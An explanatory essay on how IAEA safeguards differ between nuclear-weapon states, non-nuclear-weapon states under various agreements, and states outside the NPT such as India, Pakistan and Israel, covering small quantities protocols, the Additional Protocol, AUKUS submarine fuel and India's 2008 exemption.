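The five nuclear-weapon states together had ten facilities under IAEA safeguards, one fewer than in 2019, when a Chinese research reactor was also included. The United States, France and China have the world's three largest fleets of power reactors, but only one power reactor across all five states was under safeguards. India, which is outside the NPT, had 16 facilities on the same basis, more than the five states combined.

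The IAEA does not publish how often it visits these sites, but two of the governments do. In France, inspectors made ten visits in 2024 and spent 61 person-days at the three plants. In Britain, they carried out 37 inspections that year. Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, reported 31 inspections in 2025 at four facilities on two sites (*Safeguards Annual Report 2025*).

The IAEA could inspect far more plants in the United States and France than it does, so short lists of eligible plants are not the only reason for the low totals. Outsiders cannot tell whether China and Russia offered few plants or the IAEA selected few, because they do not know how long those two countries' lists are.

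A French plant without IAEA inspectors may still be subject to international inspection. *Euratom and IAEA Safeguards in France* (Calvez, Barriere and colleagues, 2023) explains that Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, safeguards all of France's civilian nuclear material. Euratom inspections in Britain ended when it left the EU, and Britain's own regulator took over.

The five nuclear-weapon states have also signed Additional Protocols, which vary just as much. The American protocol lets inspectors request access to additional places on terms similar to those for non-nuclear-weapon states. The British and French protocols allow such access to a limited extent, and the Chinese and Russian ones do not provide for it.

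### Is the difference discriminatory?

Many governments think it is discriminatory to inspect nuclear-weapon states less than others. In 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, called on the five nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards. In 2013 a coalition that includes Japan, Germany and Australia, all American allies, asked for more safeguards in the five states to reduce the discrimination.

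The usual defence is that inspecting civilian plants reveals very little in a state that is allowed to keep nuclear weapons. Suppose inspectors found ten kilograms of plutonium missing from a civilian store in the United States. They might have uncovered a theft or bad bookkeeping, but probably not a breach of the NPT, which does not limit how many weapons the United States makes. The US government also has military plutonium and little reason to take more from a civilian store. The same discovery in Japan could mean that Japan was building a bomb.

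Inspections in nuclear-weapon states serve a purpose in only a few cases. The only American site under inspection is a vault at Savannah River in South Carolina that holds plutonium the United States no longer wants for weapons. Inspections there can show other governments whether the material stays out of the arsenal. Britain has agreed with the IAEA to keep its separated civilian plutonium under safeguards as it moves to a new store, starting in 2028. Either country could legally withdraw its material, but the IAEA would know. Inspectors could also help to check material that another country supplied on condition that it stay in peaceful use.

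The other defence is that inspectors are scarce. Britain had 31 inspections at four facilities in 2025, or nearly eight per facility. At that rate, covering the whole American list would take more than 2,300 inspections a year. The real number would be lower, because many sites need fewer visits than a plutonium store or an enrichment plant. But tracking material that the United States could legally turn into weapons would still take a great deal of effort, and the inspectors doing it would be unavailable for countries where diversion would matter more.

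Neither defence deals with West Germany and Japan's actual complaint, which was about sharing a burden. The voluntary offers have done less to share it than the Americans' stated purpose implies. Inspecting a government plutonium vault does not even out the burden between commercial competitors, because the vault does not compete with any fuel factory. In practice, how closely inspectors watch a plant depends more on which country it is in than on what it does, as the enrichment company Urenco shows. Its plants in Germany and the Netherlands are under compulsory safeguards. The IAEA also inspects its enrichment plant in Britain, but as of 2020 its plant in New Mexico only sent the IAEA accounting data. Three American fuel factories had the same arrangement.

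But the commercial damage seems to have been smaller than governments feared. Urenco has operated for decades with safeguards on its German and Dutch plants, so inspection can hardly be ruinous. The remaining questions are mainly whether the arrangement is fair and whether governments that write demanding rules have to follow them.

Nuclear-weapon states could share some of the burden more cheaply by reporting accounting data. In 2025 Britain sent the IAEA more than a thousand reports on its civilian nuclear material, with about half a million lines of data, although inspectors visited only four facilities. The other nuclear-weapon states could report on all their civilian material in the same way, and the IAEA could check a small random sample. This would catch few violations, but operators everywhere would keep records to a similar standard. If the five states also paid the full cost, including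 training extra inspectors, the objection that inspectors are scarce would be much weaker.

A comprehensive safeguards agreement exists to verify that a state has no nuclear weapons programme, so the five nuclear-weapon states could not fully meet the same obligations as other states while they keep their weapons. In its final document, the 2010 Review Conference foresaw universal comprehensive safeguards "once the complete elimination of nuclear weapons has been achieved", as Brazil reminded other parties in 2025. The case for inspecting the five less therefore depends on their being allowed to keep nuclear weapons for now, even though they were supposed to be negotiating the elimination of those weapons.

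### The promise to disarm

The world's nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, compared with a peak of more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). The nuclear-weapon states can reasonably cite this drop of more than 80 per cent in their defence. But the peak came about fifteen years after the NPT entered into force, and in the year to early 2026 the total fell by only 144, while the number of weapons deployed and ready to use rose significantly.

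Arms control talks between the United States and Russia stagnated throughout 2025, and New START, the last treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. China is rapidly building up its forces, and all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty are modernising theirs. Article VI of the treaty requires negotiations in good faith, and it is hard to find any that would qualify. The five can argue that the security situation makes disarmament unrealistic at present, but after 56 years, that sounds to many other governments like a permanent excuse. Researchers have studied whether such resentment makes states cooperate less on non-proliferation.

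Some of those governments wrote the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which drops the two classes and bans nuclear weapons for every party. It was adopted in 2017 and has been in force since 2021. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026), its duties include declaring any nuclear weapons, eliminating them, removing any that belong to another state, and having a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. A nuclear-armed state could join, but it would have to destroy its arsenal and accept safeguards designed to show that it had not kept any material for weapons.

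The ban treaty has equal rules, but it has not changed inspections in any nuclear-weapon state because none of the nine has joined. Its first review conference, in late 2026, adopted nine decisions by consensus (Perera, 2026, *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*), but consensus is easier to reach when the states that would have to disarm are absent.

The NPT's 2026 Review Conference in New York ended on 22 May without an agreed outcome, the third failure in a row. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the eight-page draft forward for adoption because he saw no consensus. He said that several sections had caused difficulties, and that a very important one was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to diplomats cited in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United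 States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded plants.

Accounts of what went wrong reflect different priorities. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it was occupying. In an interview with Chernenko (2026), *Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия*, Andrei Belousov, who led Russia's delegation in 2026, blamed American and Israeli actions.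 Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use.

The division of states into two classes only partly explains this. None of the three conferences broke down mainly over Article VI, and Iran had breached its safeguards agreement. But Iran's complaint did draw on the inequality, since two nuclear-armed states had bombed safeguarded plants in Iran, which has no nuclear weapons.

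## Why do states with the same treaty status face different inspections?

Every non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. But governments have signed different supplements to that agreement, and the IAEA has some freedom in how it allocates its inspectors. Inspectors can ask to take samples almost anywhere in some countries but have no right to inspect anything in others.

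The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Xinhua says they took place in 191 states, but that is probably the number of states with safeguards agreements, since North Korea admits no inspectors and about a dozen small states have never had to admit any.

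### What a comprehensive agreement requires

Comprehensive agreements follow a single model, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153 after its document number. Full accounting starts once nuclear material is pure enough to be enriched or made into fuel, so it does not cover mines or ore processing.

The state divides its plants into "material balance areas", zones in which it can measure everything that enters and leaves. It sends the IAEA an initial report on all its material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. After that it reports changes monthly and takes a physical inventory from time to time. The gap between the books and the stocktaking is the "material unaccounted for":

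material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. Its recorded stock is then 520 kg. If the stocktaking total is 518 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for, and inspectors have to judge whether measurement error explains the difference.

Routine inspections usually take place at points agreed in advance. Ad hoc inspections check a state's initial report and material crossing its border. If the IAEA finds the state's information inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, which may include other locations. It has very rarely done so, and North Korea refused its request in 1993.

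The stated objective is to detect, in a timely way, any diversion of a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The IAEA uses 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 10 tonnes for natural uranium, which needs a great deal of further processing. The goal is hard to meet by accounting alone. In a plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 0.1 per cent is 8 kg, a whole significant quantity. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and seals. In 2025 they had nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals.

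Even the model text allows some differences. Each state negotiates its own "subsidiary arrangements" with the IAEA and can object to individual inspectors. Members and the IAEA each pay their own safeguards costs, but states that do not belong to the IAEA, such as Andorra and Bhutan, are supposed to reimburse the Agency's costs in full. A state without a vote in the Agency can therefore owe it more for inspections, though the bill should be small for a country with hardly any nuclear material.

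### Exceptions for states with very little material

More than half of the states with comprehensive agreements also have a small quantities protocol. In mid-2025, 86 protocols had the revised text and 13 had the original, according to the IAEA.

To qualify under the original text, a state had to have no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor, and had to stay below the limits INFCIRC/153 sets for exemptions that any state can request. Those limits are ten tonnes of natural uranium, 20 tonnes of thorium, and one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts towards that kilogram as its weight times its enrichment, while uranium enriched to a lower level counts as its weight times five times the square of its enrichment. The kilogram is therefore equivalent to about 1.1 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, or 80 kg enriched to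 5 per cent.

These limits are sensible and well below a significant quantity for the most dangerous materials. But the original protocol suspends both the initial report and the IAEA's right to verify anything, so the Agency has to take the state's word that it is below the limits.

According to the IAEA, its Board decided in 2005 that the original small quantities protocol was a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a revised text. A state with the revised protocol must send an initial report and let inspectors in, and it loses the protocol once it decides to build a nuclear facility. But under INFCIRC/153 both parties must consent to amending an agreement, so the Board could stop offering the old text but could not withdraw it from governments that already had it. Twenty years later, some governments still have the old text.

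The IAEA has since applied mild pressure. Each year it publishes a conclusion on whether states' nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. For 2024 it stopped drawing that conclusion for states with original protocols, saying that too much time had passed since 2005. Six states, including Cyprus, Oman and Zambia, amended or gave up their original protocols in the year to June 2025.

The sixth was Saudi Arabia, where the exception mattered more because the country was preparing to start its first reactor. The Board had approved the Saudi protocol in June 2005, about three months before it changed the rules. VOA (2024) reported that Saudi Arabia's energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, promised in September 2023 to move to full safeguards, and told the General Conference a year later that his government had formally requested the change in July. The protocol ended on 31 December 2024,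 according to the IAEA's *An agreement by Exchange of Letters with the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

The change was a smaller concession than it may seem, because a small research reactor in Riyadh was close to starting up, and loading it with fuel would have ended the exception anyway. Saudi Arabia did choose the date, and it gave inspectors time to prepare before the fuel arrived. But it accepted only the ordinary obligations of a comprehensive agreement. Henderson, an analyst at the Washington Institute, noted that when the minister made his promise in 2023, he did not say whether his country would accept the Additional Protocol.

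Still, this is a reasonable way for an exception to end. The original protocol made the exception depend on a fact about the state's nuclear programme, so the exception lost its basis when that fact was about to change. Governments with no plans for a reactor have had much less reason to give up the exception quickly.

### The Additional Protocol and early design information

A comprehensive agreement covers both declared and hidden material, but in practice inspectors checked declared material for the first two decades, until Iraq was found in 1991 to have run a secret weapons programme while under safeguards. North Korea's false declarations came to light soon afterwards. According to the IAEA, its Board approved the Additional Protocol in May 1997 to give the agency legal authority to look for undeclared activities as well.

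Besides its nuclear material, a state with the protocol must declare its uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle even if it involves no nuclear material, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask for "complementary access", normally with 24 hours' notice. They may visit any place on a nuclear site and, under tighter conditions, other locations, to take environmental samples or resolve an inconsistency in the state's declarations.

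The European Union calls a comprehensive agreement with an Additional Protocol the "current verification standard" under the NPT. Others, including Brazil, stress that the protocol is voluntary. Both descriptions are fair, which is why the difference in inspections has lasted. A government can also apply the protocol without ratifying it and later stop, as Iran did in 2021.

States can also differ in how early they must tell the IAEA about new plants. INFCIRC/153 requires a state to send design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, and leaves the deadline to the subsidiary arrangements. The original Code 3.1 of those arrangements normally set the deadline at 180 days before the material arrived, when a plant may be nearly finished. In 1992 the Board endorsed a modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to send information as soon as it decides to build.

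Iran accepted the modified code in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was going back to the old one. The IAEA replied that a state could not do this alone, and under the model text, changes to the subsidiary arrangements do need both sides' agreement. Iran told the IAEA about its underground enrichment plant at Fordow only in September 2009, well after construction had begun, and argued that the old deadline applied. In June 2026 the IAEA was asking to examine and verify design information for another Iranian enrichment plant, at Isfahan.

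### One laboratory in three states

Suppose three non-nuclear-weapon states have different agreements, but in each one a government institute secretly sets up the same small laboratory in an ordinary office building. The laboratory holds 50 kg of natural uranium, mined and purified domestically, and its chemists are learning to turn it into metal, one of the steps towards a weapon. Each state's only other nuclear material is a few kilograms of uranium that a university uses for teaching.

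| | Original small quantities protocol | Comprehensive agreement alone | Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state has to report | Imports and exports of nuclear material | All nuclear material, at the university and the laboratory | The same, plus mines, fuel-cycle research and sensitive manufacturing |
| Where inspectors can go | Nowhere without an invitation | The university; elsewhere through a special inspection | The university site, the mine, and other places to take samples or resolve an inconsistency |
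| What might expose the laboratory | A tip-off, satellite images or published research | The same, or traces and records at the university | All of these, or a mismatch between the wider declarations |

The first state could argue that it did not have to report the laboratory, because the uranium never crossed a border and is far below the ten-tonne limit. This argument would require the laboratory to be too small to count as a nuclear facility. The state's promise not to build weapons would still apply. If the IAEA heard about the laboratory, the Board could demand urgent action under the part of the agreement that the protocol leaves in force, but inspectors could not simply visit it.

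The second government is clearly violating its agreement by not declaring the uranium, but inspectors may miss it for years. They would audit the university and find that its books balance, because the laboratory's uranium was never in them. Accounting is a good way to detect material removed from a declared stock, but the laboratory did not take any. The same would largely be true under the revised small quantities protocol, except that inspectors would visit less often.

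A government that hides the laboratory from its accounts would presumably also leave it out of its Additional Protocol declarations. But it would now have to give a consistent account of its mine, research programme and purchases, which inspectors could compare with satellite images and scientific papers. If they suspected the office building and had its address, they could ask to sample it for uranium particles. The state might say it could not provide access and offer another way of answering their question. The protocol therefore makes the laboratory riskier to run but does not guarantee that anyone will find it.

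The size of the laboratory matters too. Fifty kilograms of natural uranium is half a per cent of a significant quantity, so inspectors who missed it would not have missed enough material for a bomb. The danger is that the state could learn from the experiments how to do the same thing on a larger scale.

### What the IAEA is willing to conclude

The IAEA's yearly conclusions reflect these differences in access. The table gives the conclusions for 2024, as compiled by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA).

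| Agreement | States | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities; evaluation of undeclared activities continuing |
| Comprehensive, without Additional Protocol | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
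| Comprehensive, with original small quantities protocol | 15 | None |
| Voluntary offer | 5 | Safeguarded material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as allowed |
| Item-specific | 3 | Safeguarded items remained in peaceful activities |
| NPT party without an agreement in force | 3 | None |

The IAEA calls the finding in the first row the "broader conclusion" because it also covers undeclared material. Only states with an Additional Protocol can receive it. One of the fifteen states with an original small quantities protocol also had an Additional Protocol but received no conclusion of any kind.

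According to the European Union, the IAEA again drew the broader conclusion for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating 63. Guinea and Somalia brought agreements and protocols into force in 2026, which should raise the totals to about 185 comprehensive agreements, 140 of them with the protocol.

The IAEA's conclusion about a state can depend on things its government does not control. The IAEA could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine in 2025 because the war kept inspectors from verifying some of the material Ukraine had declared. The agency found no sign of a proliferation problem there. By contrast, it drew no conclusion about the material at several Iranian plants because Iran did not cooperate.

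States that get the broader conclusion usually move to "integrated safeguards", a combination of measures that often allows fewer routine inspections of declared material. In 2024, 71 of the 75 states with the conclusion were under integrated safeguards. A state that gives inspectors wider access may therefore be inspected less often.

The lack of Additional Protocols in some states seems to matter more than the original small quantities protocols still in force. Most of the states with those old protocols would struggle to build a serious nuclear programme unnoticed. Brazil has an enrichment industry and no Additional Protocol, so the IAEA has fewer ways to check whether Brazil's declarations are complete and can offer less assurance that they are. This doesn't suggest that Brazil is hiding anything.

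### Regional inspectorates

Brazil justifies its inspection arrangements partly by pointing to ABACC, the joint inspectorate it set up with Argentina in 1991. Before then, both countries had for years run nuclear plants outside full safeguards. Under ABACC, each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. Both countries, ABACC and the IAEA are parties to a single "quadripartite" comprehensive safeguards agreement.

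The European inspectorate, Euratom, is older than the NPT. When its members signed the treaty, they said that safeguards would have to come through an agreement among Euratom, its member states and the IAEA that left their existing rights and obligations intact. The preamble of the resulting agreement, reproduced by Law Insider, records this condition. European operators report to Euratom, which passes the accounts on to the IAEA.

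A regional inspectorate can make a state's obligations heavier or lighter. Both Euratom and the IAEA inspect nuclear plants in Germany. But INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to make full use of a state's own accounting system and avoid duplicating its work, so a competent regional body can reduce the IAEA's workload. The IAEA must still make independent measurements and reach its own conclusions, because neighbouring states may have political reasons to inspect one another leniently.

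ABACC has also helped Argentina and Brazil resist the Additional Protocol. Since 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls, has accepted a regional arrangement of this kind as a temporary alternative to the protocol when its members sell enrichment or reprocessing technology. Mutual inspections build confidence between the two former rivals, and Argentine engineers probably know what to look for in a Brazilian plant. But the arrangement is an imperfect substitute for the protocol because it doesn't give the IAEA the wider declarations and access it would need to find an undeclared laboratory in an office building.

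### Should inspectors treat every state alike?

Some differences come from the IAEA itself. It used to apply much the same checklist to every plant of a given type in every country. This was even-handed, but it sent most inspectors to the countries with the most plants, such as Japan, Canada and Germany, whether or not those plants offered the easiest route to a weapon. The IAEA has gradually replaced the checklists with a separate approach for each country, under what it calls the state-level concept.

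A team in the IAEA's Department of Safeguards lists the ways a state could get enough material for a bomb and estimates how long each would take. It then sorts these "acquisition paths" into those that would take up to two years, two to five years, or more than five years. A country with separated plutonium in store may have a path in the shortest category, while a country with one research reactor and no way to process its fuel may have only long ones. The team sets higher detection goals for shorter paths and more sensitive material. It then picks inspections, samples and satellite images to meet those goals, using only the rights that the state's agreement gives the IAEA.

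The efficiency argument for this is strong, and INFCIRC/153 directs the IAEA to concentrate on material that a state could readily turn into weapons. The European Union supports the concept for this reason.

Russia led the criticism when the IAEA expanded the state-level concept in the early 2010s, and several developing countries shared its concerns. They feared that IAEA officials would decide which governments looked suspicious, perhaps using intelligence from rival states, and present these judgments as technical. Some of the factors the IAEA considers do give grounds for that concern. Inspectors can count a state's nuclear plants fairly easily, but how well the state has cooperated is a matter of opinion. The IAEA responded in 2014 with a long explanatory document, which the General Conference welcomed.

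The IAEA has also tried to make the method more uniform. From 2019 it standardised how teams estimate the length of each path, using a model secret plant with fixed processing times. The European Commission and experts from thirteen countries, including Russia and Brazil, helped define this model. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the new procedure to 45 of the states with the broader conclusion. The expected number of visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of them and rose slightly for a few.

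These results suggest that less is at stake in the dispute than either side argues. So far the revised procedure has neither freed many inspectors nor shifted many of them towards unpopular governments. But the IAEA tried it first on states with the broader conclusion, where disagreements are least likely. The agency has not yet extended it to states without an Additional Protocol, and will consider the nuclear-weapon states and the states outside the NPT only later.

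Standard path times also cannot remove judgement from the decision to follow up a tip or question a declaration. Several managers and a committee review the team's approach before the head of the department approves it, but nobody outside the IAEA reviews it at that stage. A government that suspects bias can ask the Board to consider how the IAEA is applying its agreement, and can take some disputes to arbitration. But the Board is a political body, and a state that distrusts the secretariat may not trust the Board much more. Letting a few independent experts confidentially compare the plans for similar states would do more to answer the objection than another explanatory document.

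### Submarine fuel

The largest exception in INFCIRC/153 is paragraph 14, which no state has ever used. It allows a non-nuclear-weapon state to take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military purpose other than weapons, such as powering a submarine. Negotiators in the early 1970s included it because the NPT bans nuclear explosives but not military reactors.

The state must first assure the IAEA that it will not use the material for weapons and that the plan breaks no earlier promise of peaceful use. The two then agree when safeguards will stop and when they will resume, which must happen as soon as the material returns to peaceful activities. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material. The IAEA has no say over the military activity and no right to classified information about it. It is also supposed to give its agreement "as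 promptly as possible".

Australia would probably be the first to use the exception. Under AUKUS, a defence partnership with the United States and Britain, it plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines fuelled with highly enriched uranium. Britain and the United States must report nuclear material they transfer to Australia (IAEA, 2023). According to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna, their agreement with Australia allows a transfer only after Australia has concluded an arrangement with the IAEA. Australia and the IAEA were still negotiating that arrangement in June 2026. The Mission told the Board that they were discussing how to define the material balance area and how to inspect the new sites the programme will need.

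The AUKUS partners argue in *Australia's naval nuclear propulsion AUKUS update to IAEA Board of Governors* (2024) that the material will stay under IAEA oversight and that inspectors will be able to verify at every stage that Australia has not diverted it. They add in *Nuclear safeguards AUKUS statement to the IAEA Board of Governors* (2025) that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval reactors.

Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, sees the provision as a critical weakness. He expects Australia, Brazil and South Korea (which began seeking nuclear submarines in late 2025) to use a total of several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium, some of it weapons-grade. A thousand kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 per cent contains about 37 significant quantities.

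The partners are right about what the drafters intended, but that does not show the exception is safe. Their promise of continuous oversight goes beyond what paragraph 14 requires, so its safety depends on what Australia accepts in the arrangement. Sealed reactors would help, because removing the fuel would be slow and hard to hide. Australia also has an Additional Protocol and has said it will not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel for the programme. Inspectors would still have to account for a reactor that spends months at sea and whose design they may not see.

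Brazil's submarine programme raises different problems. Brazil plans to use low-enriched uranium, which is much less useful for a weapon, but it makes the fuel itself and has no Additional Protocol. Its quadripartite agreement provides for "special procedures" for submarine fuel, which Brazil has been discussing with ABACC and the IAEA, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Agenda item 5(e)*. The IAEA might need to know more about how Brazil makes the fuel and less about how Brazil could remove it from a reactor.

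Each arrangement is formally bilateral, but InDepthNews argues that both will set precedents for every other non-nuclear-weapon state. That seems right, because South Korea, or later Japan, could ask for the most lenient terms in either one, and the IAEA would struggle to refuse without explaining why one government in good standing deserves more trust than another.

The Board's role is also unsettled. The Director General has promised to send it Australia's arrangement for "appropriate action", which could mean approving the terms or merely taking note of them. A vote would give other non-nuclear-weapon states some influence over an exception they might later want to use or have to accept. It would also give two non-parties, India and Pakistan, a say in how much of Australia's submarine fuel stays under safeguards.

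## What do states outside the treaty owe, and what can they gain?

India has nuclear-powered submarines, and it did not need the IAEA's consent to fuel them. The rules on submarine fuel are in comprehensive safeguards agreements, and India does not have one because it never joined the NPT. Pakistan and Israel never joined either. All three have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not admit it. Each lets inspectors into some of its nuclear plants under item-specific agreements, mostly because foreign suppliers would not otherwise have sold it reactors or fuel.

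States outside the treaty still have some duties. Since 2004 the UN Security Council has required every state to control exports that could help terrorists and other private groups get nuclear weapons. According to Hiroshima Prefecture, India, Israel and Pakistan all have export controls, including "catch-all" rules for unlisted goods that could be useful in a weapons programme. But nothing obliges the three to let inspectors into a plant they built themselves.

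### Inspections that follow the goods

A government that sells a reactor usually wants proof that the buyer will not make bombs with it. The two governments can ask the IAEA to check, and the buyer then signs a safeguards agreement for what it has bought. The IAEA's 1968 rules for such agreements (INFCIRC/66) also cover projects the Agency itself supplies and plants a state offers voluntarily.

Under these rules, described in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), safeguards extend from the reactor to the nuclear material used in it. If the buyer loads its own uranium into a safeguarded reactor, safeguards cover that uranium and the plutonium that forms in it. If the buyer then uses this plutonium as fuel in a second, uninspected reactor, safeguards also cover the new material made there.

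Mixed fuel is an exception. When safeguarded fuel supplies less than 30 per cent of the fissionable isotopes in an otherwise uninspected reactor, only a matching share of the new plutonium comes under safeguards. If such a reactor made 10 kg of plutonium, inspectors would follow 2 kg with a 20 per cent share of safeguarded fuel and all 10 kg with a 30 per cent share.

Safeguards stop applying to nuclear material when it goes back to the supplier, when it is used up or too diluted to matter, or when the agreement expires. A state can also free material from safeguards by replacing it with an equal amount of the same element, of similar quality, from its unsafeguarded stock.

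An item-specific agreement is stricter than a comprehensive one in one respect. The buyer promises not to use the safeguarded items "to further any military purpose", in the words of a 1989 IAEA study, and this rules out nuclear submarines as well as bombs. But the state does not have to declare the rest of its nuclear material. Japan would violate its comprehensive agreement if it secretly built a laboratory for turning uranium into metal, but India could build one without violating its item-specific agreement, as long as the laboratory used no safeguarded material.

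### What inspectors see in the three countries

The middle column below comes from the IAEA's annual report for 2024, as summarised by Hiroshima Prefecture.

| State | Facilities under safeguards | Main sites outside safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| India | 11 power reactors, 3 fuel fabrication plants, 2 storage sites | Eight older power reactors, fast breeder reactors, a plutonium production reactor, enrichment |
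| Pakistan | 7 power reactors, 2 research reactors, 1 storage site | Plutonium production reactors at Khushab, enrichment, reprocessing |
| Israel | 1 research reactor | The Dimona reactor and its reprocessing plant |

The numbers have changed little. At the end of 2019, Hiroshima for Global Peace counted 14 facilities in India, nine in Pakistan and one in Israel.

The IAEA's yearly conclusion for the three countries covers only the safeguarded items because the Agency does not have access to all of their nuclear facilities, as Nuclear Engineering International noted of the finding for 2023.

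Pakistan's power reactors are all under safeguards because Canada and China supplied them. Inspecting them reveals little about its weapons programme, which relies on plants Pakistan built separately. Israel's inspected reactor came from the United States. France helped build the Dimona reactor in the late 1950s without requiring IAEA inspections, and Israel has never accepted them there. Israel has no nuclear power stations, so it needs little foreign fuel, and suppliers therefore cannot use fuel sales to press it for wider access.

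Other governments have tried resolutions instead. According to the IAEA, the General Conference asked in 1988 for a study of safeguards in the Middle East "pending the acceptance by Israel" of inspections at all its nuclear facilities. In 2009 the Conference called on Israel to join the NPT and accept comprehensive safeguards, by 49 votes to 45 with 16 abstentions. Asculai objected in his article for INSS that the resolution did not mention India or Pakistan, which had openly tested weapons, and that even the Conference's condemnation of their 1998 tests had not named them. He has a point about consistency, but it supports naming all three countries. The resolutions have not led Israel to open Dimona to inspectors.

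### India's route to an exemption

India took part in negotiating the NPT in the 1960s but refused to sign it, calling the treaty's division of states into two classes discriminatory. India also had a security motive. China had defeated it in a border war in 1962, tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, and would be one of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states.

In May 1974 India set off a nuclear device and called it a peaceful explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, which used heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the sale predated IAEA safeguards and no inspectors were checking.

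The main exporters decided they needed common rules, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group first met in November 1975. It is an arrangement between governments rather than a treaty. Members agree on export guidelines by consensus, and each applies them through its own licences.

At first the group required safeguards only on the goods sold. In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it had safeguards on all its nuclear material. India had tested too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, so the suppliers applied this rule to it. Apart from some existing contracts and exceptions for safety, India could not buy reactors or fuel from them without placing its weapons programme under safeguards.

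By the mid-2000s India did not have enough uranium to run its power reactors at full capacity. On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that Bush would seek to change American law and the Suppliers Group's rules to allow nuclear trade with India. In return, India would separate its civilian and military plants and put the civilian ones under safeguards.

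India's 2006 separation plan listed as civilian 14 of the 22 power reactors then operating or under construction. (The IAEA counts 11 rather than 14, probably because it treats some pairs of reactors as one facility.) Six of the 14 were already under safeguards or due to be, because foreign suppliers had required it, so the plan extended safeguards to the other eight. India chose which reactors to list. The eight reactors it left off the list also supply electricity to the public, so "civilian" in the plan means that India has agreed to inspections, whatever the plant is used for.

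The remaining steps came quickly. The IAEA's Board approved India's new safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008. On 6 September the Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule on comprehensive safeguards, after Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and a few others insisted on tougher conditions. India helped persuade them by restating its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. The United States and India signed their own trade agreement in October, which took effect in December.

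### What India accepted

India's safeguards agreement, in force since 2009, borrows heavily from the 1968 rules. Paragraph 55 of the *Official Text of India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Part II* (2008) allows the IAEA to inspect "any items subject to this Agreement". Paragraph 57 repeats the older instruction to keep inspections to the minimum needed.

Under this umbrella agreement, India adds plants to an annex as it opens them to inspection, instead of negotiating a new agreement for each one. Unlike the United States, which can remove plants from its own list, India cannot simply take a plant out of the annex. Safeguards on a plant end only when India and the IAEA agree that it is no longer usable for nuclear work.

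The agreement's preamble says that India may take "corrective measures" to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign fuel supplies stop, but does not define them. Critics worried that India might use the phrase to justify ending inspections, perhaps after suppliers cut it off over another nuclear test. None of the operative articles gives India a right to do so, but a preamble can affect how lawyers interpret a text, and it would have been better to settle the matter in 2008.

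India also brought an Additional Protocol into force in July 2014. It requires India to provide some information and protects classified data, but it does not give inspectors complementary access. Hiroshima Prefecture compares it with the protocols of China and Russia. The IAEA has not begun negotiating anything similar with Pakistan or Israel.

Besides accepting safeguards, India promised to follow the Suppliers Group's export guidelines, not to transfer enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that lacked it, and to work towards a treaty ending the production of nuclear material for weapons. It accepted no limit on its arsenal and no duty to disarm.

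### What India gained

The exemption allowed India to buy reactors and uranium for its safeguarded plants. Russia, France, Kazakhstan and Canada then supplied uranium, which eased the shortage.

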